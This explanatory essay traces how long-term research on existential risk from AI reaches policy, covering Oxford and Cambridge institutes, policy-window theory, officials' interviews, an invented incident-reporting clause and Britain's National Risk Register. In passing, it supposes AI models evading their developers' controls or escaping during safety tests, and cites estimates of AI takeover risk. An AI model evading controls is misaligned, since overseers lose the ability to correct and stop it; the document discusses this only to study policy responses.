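# How long-term research on existential risk from AI reaches government policy and planning

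## What existential-risk research produces and how governments decide

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to achieve most of what it otherwise might. A handful of philosophers and scientists began to study it around the turn of the century, alongside nuclear war and engineered diseases. Governments took an interest later. A researcher may spend years on how the coming decades could go, while an official usually has to give a minister one proposal with a cost and a legal basis. Think tanks, expert panels and planning units connect the two. Which ideas reach policy depends partly on the kind of ideas researchers produce and partly on how governments make decisions.

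### The basic terms

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale, gave the field its standard definition of existential risk in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition depends on what people know at the time. The first atomic test counts as an existential risk because some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

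Existential catastrophes include disasters that leave survivors unable to rebuild society, according to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017). Oxford researchers wrote the report with funding from Finland's foreign ministry.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term for anything that could cause death and destruction on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe with or without being an existential one. The Global Priorities Project cites models in which a regional war with 100 weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, but it considers a war of that size unlikely to cause extinction. In one model of an exchange of 4,000 weapons between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by about 8°C and farming becomes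 impossible for four or five years. Some people might survive in parts of Australia and New Zealand, though very precariously. Because the climate effects are highly uncertain, nobody can say exactly at what point a nuclear war would become an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom gave several reasons why ordinary risk management fails for existential risks. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by changing their habits after suffering them, but they could not recover from an existential disaster and do better next time. Prevention is also a global public good. A country that funds it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so each country has reason to do too little.

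Macrostrategy is research on how present choices affect humanity's very long-run prospects, and on which considerations should guide those choices. Researchers look especially for what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would overturn a plan. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, guesses that only dozens of people do this work on AI full time. It also concedes that their questions are usually several steps away from anything a government could act on.

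One macrostrategy question about AI is whether the world is safer with one project far ahead or several level, if AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems with little human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Work on this question tends to produce a framework, meaning a set of concepts, distinctions and priorities for thinking about a problem. An ordinary policy question about the same technology is which companies must report a serious accident, to which office, within how many days, and what the fine is if they fail to. This calls for a rule, which states who must do what, when, and with what consequence for failing. An official with a good framework might be convinced that accident reports matter a great deal but still not know what deadline to set.

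### Where the research came from

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom noted how little systematic work existed on existential risk. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the technology writer James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history and, by Sandberg's own account, neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they paid the bills by taking on academic projects that had little to do with their main interests. In 2008, a conference and a book on global catastrophic risks began to turn scattered concerns into a field.

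AI became a central topic almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Large grants followed, including £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40.

The philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, discussed catastrophic risk in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. With the astronomer Martin Rees, they went on to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In an account of the centre's tenth anniversary (CSER, 2021), Tallinn recalled that the founders had wanted different things: close links with the British government, more influence for the topic, and in-depth academic research. The centre tried to do all three. Its staff also acknowledged that policy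 work takes time from the writing and teaching on which academic careers depend.

Researchers also began to study who should control AI, and how. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started a programme on AI governance at the Oxford institute in 2017. It became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, the team wanted to escape restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty. A network of think tanks and institutes has since formed to work on the same questions, and much of their work is closer to government than Bostrom's early papers were.

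The parent institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Sandberg counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. These complaints come from one side, but they show that an organisation can have influence with ministers and still fail to get along with its own faculty.

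The field also has internal critics. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) trace its origins to transhumanists, who hoped that technology would transform the human condition and feared that uncontrolled AI would prevent this. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, later brought in money and researchers. Beard and Hobson still see the influence of these origins in the field's heavy attention to AI and biotechnology and in its shared ethical assumptions. One chapter of their anthology, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, calls the original approach elitist and asks for more democratic methods. The complaint has some force when governments use the research, because an official who adopts the field's priorities also adopts value judgements that voters may never have discussed.

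### How a government makes a decision

Suppose a researcher convinces a British official that AI companies should have to report dangerous test results. A team, probably in the science and technology ministry, drafts a submission, a short paper that gives the minister some options and recommends one. If the minister agrees, other affected departments have to clear the proposal. The business department may object to the cost, or the Home Office may object on security grounds. Ministers share responsibility for government policy, so a serious objection can stop or weaken a proposal. If the plan needs a new law, specialist lawyers write the bill. If the government finds time for it in Parliament, Parliament amends it and votes.

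In the United States, Congress passes a statute, and an agency then drafts detailed regulations under it. The White House budget office reviews significant regulations, the public comments on a draft, and companies can ask a court to strike down the final version if the agency has gone beyond its powers.

A new policy also needs funding. In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets in reviews that usually cover several years, so a department that takes on a new duty between reviews normally has to cut spending elsewhere. In the United States, Congress usually passes one law to authorise a programme and another to fund it, so a programme can be authorised but have no money.

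These arrangements limit what anyone can seriously propose. A department can act only within its remit, and responsibility for a danger that spans computing, biology and defence is split among several departments, with none fully in charge. Britain holds a general election at least every five years and the US House of Representatives is elected every two, so the politicians who bear the burden of a precaution will often have left office before it brings any benefit, which may not be visible even if the precaution works.

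Discounting also favours the near term. British Treasury guidance has long discounted most future costs and benefits at 3.5% a year. At that rate, avoiding £1 billion of damage in 30 years' time is worth £1 billion ÷ 1.035³⁰ today, or about £356 million. Part of the discount reasonably allows for the expectation that people will be richer by then. But many existential-risk researchers start from the view that a person's wellbeing counts equally whenever that person lives, and over a century or more the two approaches produce very different valuations.

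Governments may also simply not pay attention to an issue. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, lists limited time, urgent requests, political disagreement and outside shocks among the things that keep an issue off the agenda. The review also describes a model by Michael Howlett and colleagues in which many people can help put an issue on the agenda, only those with formal authority make the decision, and more people become involved again when it has to be carried out. Outside researchers therefore mostly take no part in the decision itself.

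### Research that settles and research that seeps in

The American policy scholar Carol Weiss described how ideas from research gradually change what officials regard as a problem, which words they have for it and which answers seem sensible, without any single study deciding the matter. She called this the enlightenment function of research, or conceptual use. Specialists use the term instrumental use for a more direct process, in which an official has a question, looks for studies, weighs them and applies the result. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, think that people who study the use of evidence have relied too heavily on the instrumental model, and they prefer to start from Weiss's work.

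Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, whose career has spanned education research and policy, quotes the line and thinks this use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

Macrostrategy rarely contains a decision for anyone to make, so at first it could hardly enter government except by being talked about. Sandberg reports that a British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in a speech to the UN General Assembly. A quotation doesn't oblige anyone to act, but it does suggest that a head of government could now raise the subject without embarrassment. Sandberg remembers people sneering at many of the institute's topics some years earlier.

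Conceptual influence is also very hard to prove. A pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT both came between the founding of the Oxford institute and its closure, and either could have made ministers think harder about catastrophe even without the work of philosophers. A clause in a statute can sometimes be traced through drafts to the paper that suggested it, but a change in how people think leaves no comparable record. The people best placed to describe such a change also often have an interest in claiming credit for it.

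### Policy windows

Governments often make decisions quickly, even though ideas may reach them slowly. The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He built on the earlier "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet partly by chance. Kingdon divided this process into three streams, which Signé sets out. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after an accident or a crisis. The policy stream contains proposals developed by experts and officials, of which the most successful are technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood.

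The three streams usually develop separately. A policy window is a short period in which they come together and change becomes possible. A new government or a disaster can open one. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons why windows close: the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people believe the problem has gone away, or no single proposal emerges.

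Timing is the main difficulty in turning research into policy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution needs to exist beforehand. Most windows for policy change close before anyone has used them. A minister who wants a bill within a month needs more than a framework. This is awkward for existential-risk researchers, who would have to draft detailed rules for a technology whose shape they do not yet know and keep the drafts up to date while nobody is interested.

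Later scholars have amended Kingdon's scheme. Thomas Birkland found that a disaster does not automatically open a policy window, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Nicole Herweg and colleagues divide the window into one in which a proposal reaches the agenda and a second in which it must win enough political support to be adopted. This fits the long process of clearance and funding better than Kingdon's single window does.

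Signé reports a study in which Daniel Schiff compared social media discussion of AI with the attention Congress paid to it. Public interest led congressional interest in discussions of AI's economic effects, but not of its ethics. Schiff did not look at extinction separately, so the study does not show that public alarm about existential risk has no effect on Congress, but it does give reason not to assume that alarm alone will be enough.

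Kingdon's account is easy to overuse. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars borrow the metaphor without tying it to evidence. In hindsight, almost any success can look like a policy window that somebody spotted. The account is most useful when it prompts researchers to check whether the proposal existed before the crisis and who was advocating it.

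### Who carries the research across

The person holding it is often an intermediary, someone who turns research into a thing that a government can use. The work goes in both directions, since officials say what is feasible and the experts revise. Several kinds of intermediary have tried it with existential risk:

- Think tanks turn research into proposals for a particular department or bill and then press for them.
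- Contract research organisations study a question that a legislature or department has put to them, and report back.
- AI governance researchers look for something measurable, such as the computing power that goes into training a model, that lawyers can write into a rule.
- Planning units inside government do foresight, which is organised work on how the future could develop, usually without predicting one outcome.
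- Scenario writers outside government describe a possible future in detail, and some run exercises in which officials have to live through it for an afternoon.
- Expert panels review the evidence for many governments at once and record where scientists disagree.
- Technical institutes inside government test AI systems themselves and advise ministers on the results.
- Fellowship programmes place specialists in departments and legislators' offices, where they can help with the drafting.

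## Why officials ask for rules and researchers offer frameworks

Several of the researchers who offered frameworks when officials wanted rules stayed general on purpose and explained why. The officials who found general talk unhelpful also had good reasons.

### Why researchers hold back from writing rules

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest defence of research that does not end in a proposal. Dafoe assumes that someone, perhaps a head of state, a general, a company boss or an AI researcher, will eventually make a decision that greatly affects how AI turns out. Earlier research helps only if it leaves that person with better assets, such as a technical fix, an accurate picture of the risk or a trustworthy adviser. He calls this a two-stage asset-decision model.

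Research funders often take a narrow view that Dafoe calls the product model, in which they pay for a written answer to a specific question. This suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what a useful result would look like. Dafoe estimates that in AI governance, perhaps 80% of the value of research lies outside the written answer. People who work on a question get better at it, bring in colleagues from other disciplines, train junior researchers and gain enough standing that others listen to them. He calls this the field-building model.

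The 80% figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. Dafoe was running a research team at the time, so he had reason to like a theory in which funding researchers is worthwhile even when nobody uses their papers. He points out that researchers also have an incentive to favor the opposite view, because they win grants by promising concrete results. He also thinks trying to write good papers may still be the best way to build the field. Governments treat basic science similarly, choosing projects on their merits but justifying the spending by the skills and businesses that develop around them.

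Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their political consequences helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that avoiding an arms race would require global control. But nobody in 1913 could have drafted the agreement. In 1945 and 1946 the outcome depended on bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, the workings of the new United Nations and the quirks of a few powerful men. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who took it to the UN, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead will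 almost certainly fail, but thinks that trying to write one would leave people better prepared.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was a written plan, though, and somebody had to produce it when governments wanted one. Dafoe accepts in a footnote that the product model fits better once a problem is clear and urgent and needs a written solution. More of AI policy fits that description now than in 2020, because several legislatures have begun to write AI laws.

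Some dangers are also hard to write rules about at any time, because a rule has to name somebody who must act. Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, though no one person or group was plainly at fault. AI might do its worst damage similarly, for example by making nuclear deterrence less stable. There might then be no single company whose behaviour a regulator could change to prevent the damage.

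Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) had another reason for not recommending a policy in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They were writing for states, companies and campaigners who disagree about values. They did not want to defend one set of values against the others, so they asked how anyone's priorities should shift if machines far more intelligent than people were on the way. They call this a vector field approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here, each point is a political position that people hold now, and its arrow shows which way someone in that position should move.

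"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" looks for a function *f* that converts the importance *X* someone gives economic equality today into the importance *f*(*X*) the same person should give it in the circumstances AI might create. By the paper's calculation, paying everyone alive in 2018 $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would take an economy of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times the actual one. If AI made the world that rich, even people who care little about redistribution could accept a guaranteed minimum income, since it would take so small a share of the total. People with a wide range of starting views would then have reason to shift in the same direction. The method is useful only where such patterns exist, because if every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would just be a list of those answers.

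Bostrom and colleagues offer a set of desiderata, or qualities that a good policy should have, under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. One is that everybody exposed to the risk from AI should get some share of the benefit. They leave it to others to develop concrete options that would achieve this. They also assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence could arrive this century, and invite readers who doubt this to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. An official would find it hard to justify a request for treasury funding on that basis.

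### What officials wanted

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people for 30 to 80 minutes each from late 2019 through 2020. The interviewees included civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, as well as people from civil society and business. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked directly on catastrophic risk. The researchers started with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then followed up names that interviewees suggested, which gave them access to some very senior people.

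Interviewees' answers fell into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government. Interviewees doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and many expected governments to act only after one. They were realistic about obstacles such as competition between states, but thought that individual policymakers could have influence, often by choosing the right words. Several put more hope in scientists, companies and funders than in governments.

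One leading AI policymaker told interviewers how hard it was to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Another interviewee, who had moved from government research to civil society, compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about the next thing. A UN specialist in health security said that when a health ministry asks a treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what exactly that means and what return it can expect, and budget officials have no standard definition of the word.

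Interviewees also tended to turn quickly from possible threats to things they could already do. During the first months of Covid-19, a British research official who was asked about future technology was soon discussing red tape and links to central government. Nathan and Hyams noticed that people who dealt with specific problems every day were especially wary of ambitious plans for new systems.

These officials could still use ideas from research that came in a form they could act on. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that a certain catastrophic risk deserved more attention, then helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive. By the interviewee's account, the change directed significant money to research on the ethics of the subject, although the member neither cared about nor understood the issue. Another interviewee thought that the phrase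 "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" might be better received. Nathan and Hyams suspect that the alarming phrase is still useful for rousing the public.

Sixteen interviews are enough to show that an attitude exists but too few to show how common it is, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their findings represent policymakers in general. Finding interviewees initially through trusted contacts may also have favoured people with some patience for the topic. The most important limitation is that the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. At the time, most legislators had little reason to think about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time).

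Newer evidence is patchy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, calls for research into what policymakers need to know and where they feel least prepared. At a workshop described in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), participants attributed the AI safety community's influence to practical solutions that policymakers can implement and to tests that produce numbers, such as those of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Their impression supports the officials' complaint about general talk, but the participants were researchers in a neighbouring field, and policymakers might explain the influence differently.

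Specific rules are also harder to agree on. Highly educated US states introduce more ambitious and technically demanding AI bills, and *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills* (Desouza and Barda Picavet, 2026) finds that these bills divide stakeholders. People with very different interests can support the same framework, but once a clause specifies the companies, the deadline and the fine, each may find something to oppose.

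### The steps from framework to rule

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, describes the work as a spectrum that starts with strategy research, which looks for good high-level goals. Tactics research looks for plans to reach those goals, policy development turns the plans into concrete policies, advocates press for those policies, and civil servants and others implement them. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options (who could act, and with what powers), and prescriptive work, which makes recommendations. Maas found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. Clarke guessed that only about 60 people motivated by very long-term concerns were working on AI governance at the time, so the later steps had few people to do them.

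Bostrom and colleagues worry that developers racing to build superintelligence will spend less on safety research and tolerate fewer delays for testing. One might add that competition may lead developers to hide failures.

| Step | What exists at the end of it | Judgement added | Who is competent to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A claim: competition may lead developers to hide failures, so outsiders need to learn of them | This danger deserves attention ahead of others | Researchers on AI risk |
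| Options | A shortlist: compulsory reports, voluntary reports, inspections, protection for whistleblowers | Which of these would bring hidden failures to light | Policy analysts, with people who have run reporting schemes in other industries |
| Proposal | A recommendation: make developers of frontier AI report serious incidents to a regulator | The benefit justifies the cost and the political effort | Ministers, on the advice of officials |
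| Drafting | A clause: a developer must tell the AI regulator within 72 hours of learning that a model has evaded its controls or contributed to a death, or pay a fine of up to £10 million | Which events count, how fast, to whom, and with what penalty | Lawyers, with engineers who know what a developer can detect |
| Implementation | A form, a team to read it and a first investigation | Which reports to pursue and when to punish | The regulator's staff and, on appeal, the courts |

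Drafting involves several of the hardest decisions. The trigger in this clause covers a model that evades its developer's controls, but doesn't make clear whether an escape during a safety test counts. If it does, the companies that test most thoroughly will have the most to report and may look the most dangerous. If it doesn't, the regulator will miss the early warnings that the researchers cared about. A lawyer can write the clause either way, but needs someone who understands the tests to decide which way is better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state's governor, favours starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that reports are consistent. It also suggests combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which might catch some of what a narrow trigger leaves out. California has since passed a law with its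 own trigger.

At the 72-hour deadline, a company may still have no idea how many people the failure harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which compares existing reporting frameworks, suggests that such details could be optional or come in a follow-up report. Even the date an incident ended is ambiguous, since it could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

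The choice of who should receive a report depends partly on who has the expertise to understand it and the power to act on it. Under the European Union's recent Digital Omnibus, some AI providers now report directly to the EU's AI Office instead of through member states, with unchanged deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A country with no AI regulator must either create one or give the job to an existing body. Both options require money, so the proposal goes back to the treasury.

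The rule could lose the point of the original research if its penalty is too low. Suppose reporting a failure would delay a product and cost the developer £200 million, and the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught if it keeps quiet. If it weighs nothing else, it will report only if the fine is above £800 million (£200 million ÷ 0.25). The £10 million fine in the invented clause might match those in other laws and satisfy a lawyer, but it would not stop the developer from hiding the failure. The researcher who started with competition would be well placed to notice this, but may have had no contact with the drafters since the first step.

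### Is the research ready, and do officials have time?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that researchers have not finished their work. Muehlhauser (2021), a grantmaker, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he found it difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) raised a more practical concern, that governments needed targeted technical research before they could put existing proposals into effect. Badly designed registration or disclosure duties could burden research and favour large companies without making any product safer.

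*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open questions, many of them still a step or two away from being well-defined research projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and want the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. Their questions include which computers inspectors would need to monitor during a halt and what controls on code and hardware could make it last.

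A worldwide halt, however, requires answers to many questions that an incident-reporting duty does not. In some cases the research was ready long ago. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone had not prevented them. The same researchers want governments to set up reporting by frontier developers because it would supply evidence for their work. Waiting for better evidence before requiring reports would therefore delay some of the research needed to produce that evidence.

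Lack of time and incentive explains more of what Nathan and Hyams heard. A senior epidemiologist told them that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because people treat emergencies as unpredictable and unusual. The congressional aide's story also fits, since a few ready-made words were adopted without the member's interest. But it is one anecdote about a small change that seems to have met no organised opposition. When pressed, interviewees resisted the idea that incentives determined everything.

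Lack of time also doesn't explain why governments adopt some AI policies and not others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists 45 positive provisions for Australia and 44 for the United Kingdom across four areas of AI governance, but only two for each country concern serious incidents. Three of Israel's eight provisions do. Australian and British officials evidently had time to make AI policy, but used almost all of it on other subjects. Across all the jurisdictions, there are 27 records of some kind of required or recommended incident-reporting duty and 78 of a confirmed absence of one.

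### Is political will the bottleneck?

If ready proposals sit unused while officials work on other AI policies, the people in charge may not want the proposals enough. Segerie (2026) argues this at length in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to persuade policymakers to take AI risk seriously, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

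Segerie points out that companies do not even copy one another's good practices. Anthropic scored highest in the non-profit SaferAI's ratings of risk management, at 35%, but a company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. Governments have been slow too. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people from buying the materials to make a dangerous virus, is cheap compared with most regulation and appears in the American government's AI Action Plan, but it is still not compulsory.

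He thinks that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He quotes a count of about 202 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. Industry does not share the researchers' reluctance to lobby. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and their representatives, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

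Segerie also uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world goes on roughly as it is. Under a strong international agreement to slow down, Greenblatt first put the risk at 7% and later at about 19%. These are one person's judgements, and the size of the revision shows that nobody can estimate precisely how much political will would reduce the risk.

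Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Segerie reported that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader checked the submissions with an AI model and found that 108, about 7%, raised concerns such as loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Segerie agreed that the search had been too narrow but said that only about nine submissions were written in truly existential terms.

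It is also uncertain how much extra advocacy would achieve. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He takes this as a reason to repeat the message many times, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that more meetings would change much. His best example of success is Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together a cross-party group of MPs and set off parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The hearings are progress, but Canada has not yet turned them into a rule. In the United States, AI safety bills have mostly stalled or remained symbolic, according to *From Proposals to Enactment* (2025), which attributes the holdup to procedure.

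Critics have also questioned whether more political will is desirable yet. The American policy analyst Dean Ball fears that early action would lock in the wrong approach. People also make this argument in the dispute over how much evidence governments need before they act. Segerie answers that if the odds of an AI takeover are about even, doing nothing is much more dangerous. Another reader doubted that today's best practices would be enough for future systems. Segerie replied that people would find out by applying them, since tests and incident reports show when existing methods have begun to fail.

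The best reply to him starts from the economist Milton Friedman's idea, raised by one reader, that plans become useful mainly after a shock has changed what is politically possible. As with Kingdon's policy windows, the plan has to be ready by then. For much the same reason, Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means of halting AI development before they are willing to use it. Segerie partly agrees, but adds that in a crisis officials choose plans from people they already trust, so advocates have to start early too.

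Events in 2026 support both of them. As another reader observed, the Trump administration had been extremely sceptical of regulating AI, but placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model after demonstrations of what AI could do in cyberattacks. Political will appeared quickly once officials could see the danger. But export controls are an existing tool of trade and security policy, and they don't specify what a developer should test or which failures it should report. Someone still has to work out those details, and Segerie's own list of useful research includes similar tasks, such as deciding what the EU's AI Office should ask of companies and making red lines consistent between countries.

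## British researchers and the national risk register

Britain's National Risk Register is a public list of the emergencies that the government plans for, each scored for likelihood and impact. Emergency planners, businesses and charities use it to decide what to prepare for. Researchers who think the state is overlooking a danger therefore have good reason to want it added. A small group from Oxford and Cambridge has been trying to influence British risk planning since about 2014, and some of its members took part at several stages.

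### Ideas that came too early

Niel Bowerman, a climate physicist, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and took part in its early talks with the British government. His account of the talks is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2014, because he mentions an invitation to contribute to an annual report that the government's chief scientific adviser published in November of that year.

He and six colleagues, including Toby Ord, came up with hundreds of policies and held more than a dozen meetings with politicians, advisers and civil servants. The policymakers set most of the ideas aside without looking into them. Some would have cost the government money, and others would have made politicians lose support or credibility. Shelters for global catastrophes seemed too weird, more immigration was too unpopular, and special interests could have blocked a minimum size for pigs' gestation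 crates.

Two ideas that got further were meant to teach policymakers about risks from new technology. One was an international panel on biotechnology, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Steve Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, had already asked more than 50 experts about it. He found nobody senior who would lead it and returned his remaining funding. Biologists did not agree on whether anyone should create dangerous new pathogens for research, so the panel would have had no consensus to report. They also had less to gain from raising the alarm than climate scientists did. Climate scientists' warnings had brought in research money, while biologists would mostly be asking for restrictions on their own field.

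The other idea was an inquiry by one of Parliament's science and technology committees into "unprecedented technological risk". This was attractive because the government has to answer a committee's report in writing. But committees depend on what their witnesses tell them, and witnesses on existential risk would have had few policies to suggest and would have disagreed about those. Bowerman admits that even the Future of Humanity Institute was divided over what to do.

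The group had more success when it made no requests. Several departments circulated its report on technological risk, and the chief scientific adviser's office invited the group to write a chapter on existential risk for the annual report. Neither document obliged anyone to act. Bowerman had expected to spend his meetings persuading people that there was a problem. They readily accepted that there was and moved on to what should be done, "where I felt we had the least to say", and they expected the researchers to work out the answers.

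### A report for Finland

Bowerman's colleagues at the Global Priorities Project had another chance to supply answers in their 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry. Three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals. With help from over 50 researchers and policymakers, the Global Priorities Project reduced these to three recommendations:

- Governments should agree on rules for research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The report warns that if a country put a thick layer of particles in the stratosphere and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very fast.
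- Countries should plan and rehearse together for an engineered pandemic worse than any natural one.
- The international community should build support for reducing existential risk, through declarations, reports, training courses, political representation for future generations and perhaps a UN office.

Although the report counts AI among the leading existential risks, none of its recommendations is about AI. Perhaps nobody had a proposal on AI specific enough for diplomats to take up.

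The report's later effect is hard to show. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, which warns of catastrophic and existential risks, along with a Declaration on Future Generations. Both resemble the report's third recommendation, although they did not create a UN office for existential risk. This is weak evidence that the report influenced them. They came seven years later, out of a programme that the UN secretary-general had launched in 2021, after the pandemic began, and many other campaigners wanted similar language. On geoengineering, governments at the UN Environment Assembly failed in 2019 and again in 2024 to agree even on a review by experts.

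### A group in Parliament

In Britain, researchers next tried to get future generations represented in Parliament. A 2018 paper by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and her co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group on the subject. Any MP or peer can join such a group, but it is informal and cannot summon witnesses or make the government reply. Researchers at CSER, the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, helped MPs and peers set up the group, and the centre ran its secretariat for the first year. Haydn Belfield, one of the CSER researchers, became the centre's link with the group in 2019. He had worked with Bowerman on the early proposals and co-written the Finnish-funded report.

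The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks and opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. Lord Bird, founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, became its co-chair in February 2019. CSER researchers then advised on his draft Future Generations Bill, which included some of the 2018 paper's recommendations. The bill did not become law, as is usual for bills without government backing.

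### How the register scores a risk

The *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score each scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

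The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the register's scales for likelihood and impact. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2% to 1%, 3 means 1% to 5%, 4 means 5% to 25%, and 5 means above 25%. The chance is assessed over the next five years for accidents, diseases and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because officials think malicious threats change faster. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and the environment, and depends on the most severe consequences.

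This works well for river floods, because officials can check how often rivers have flooded. Nobody has a record of past existential catastrophes, so officials would have to rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. The table below shows how different estimates of the risk over a century would affect the score, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Chance over 100 years | Chance over five years | Score | Chance over two years | Score |
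|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.26% | 2 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 3 | 0.45% | 2 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3 | 1.4% | 3 |

At 5% or 20%, the score depends on whether officials class the hazard as malicious. It is not obvious which period they should use for an AI system that escapes human direction without anyone intending it. The risk may also vary from year to year. A hazard that could not happen for another ten years would get the lowest score now, even if preparing for it would take all ten years.

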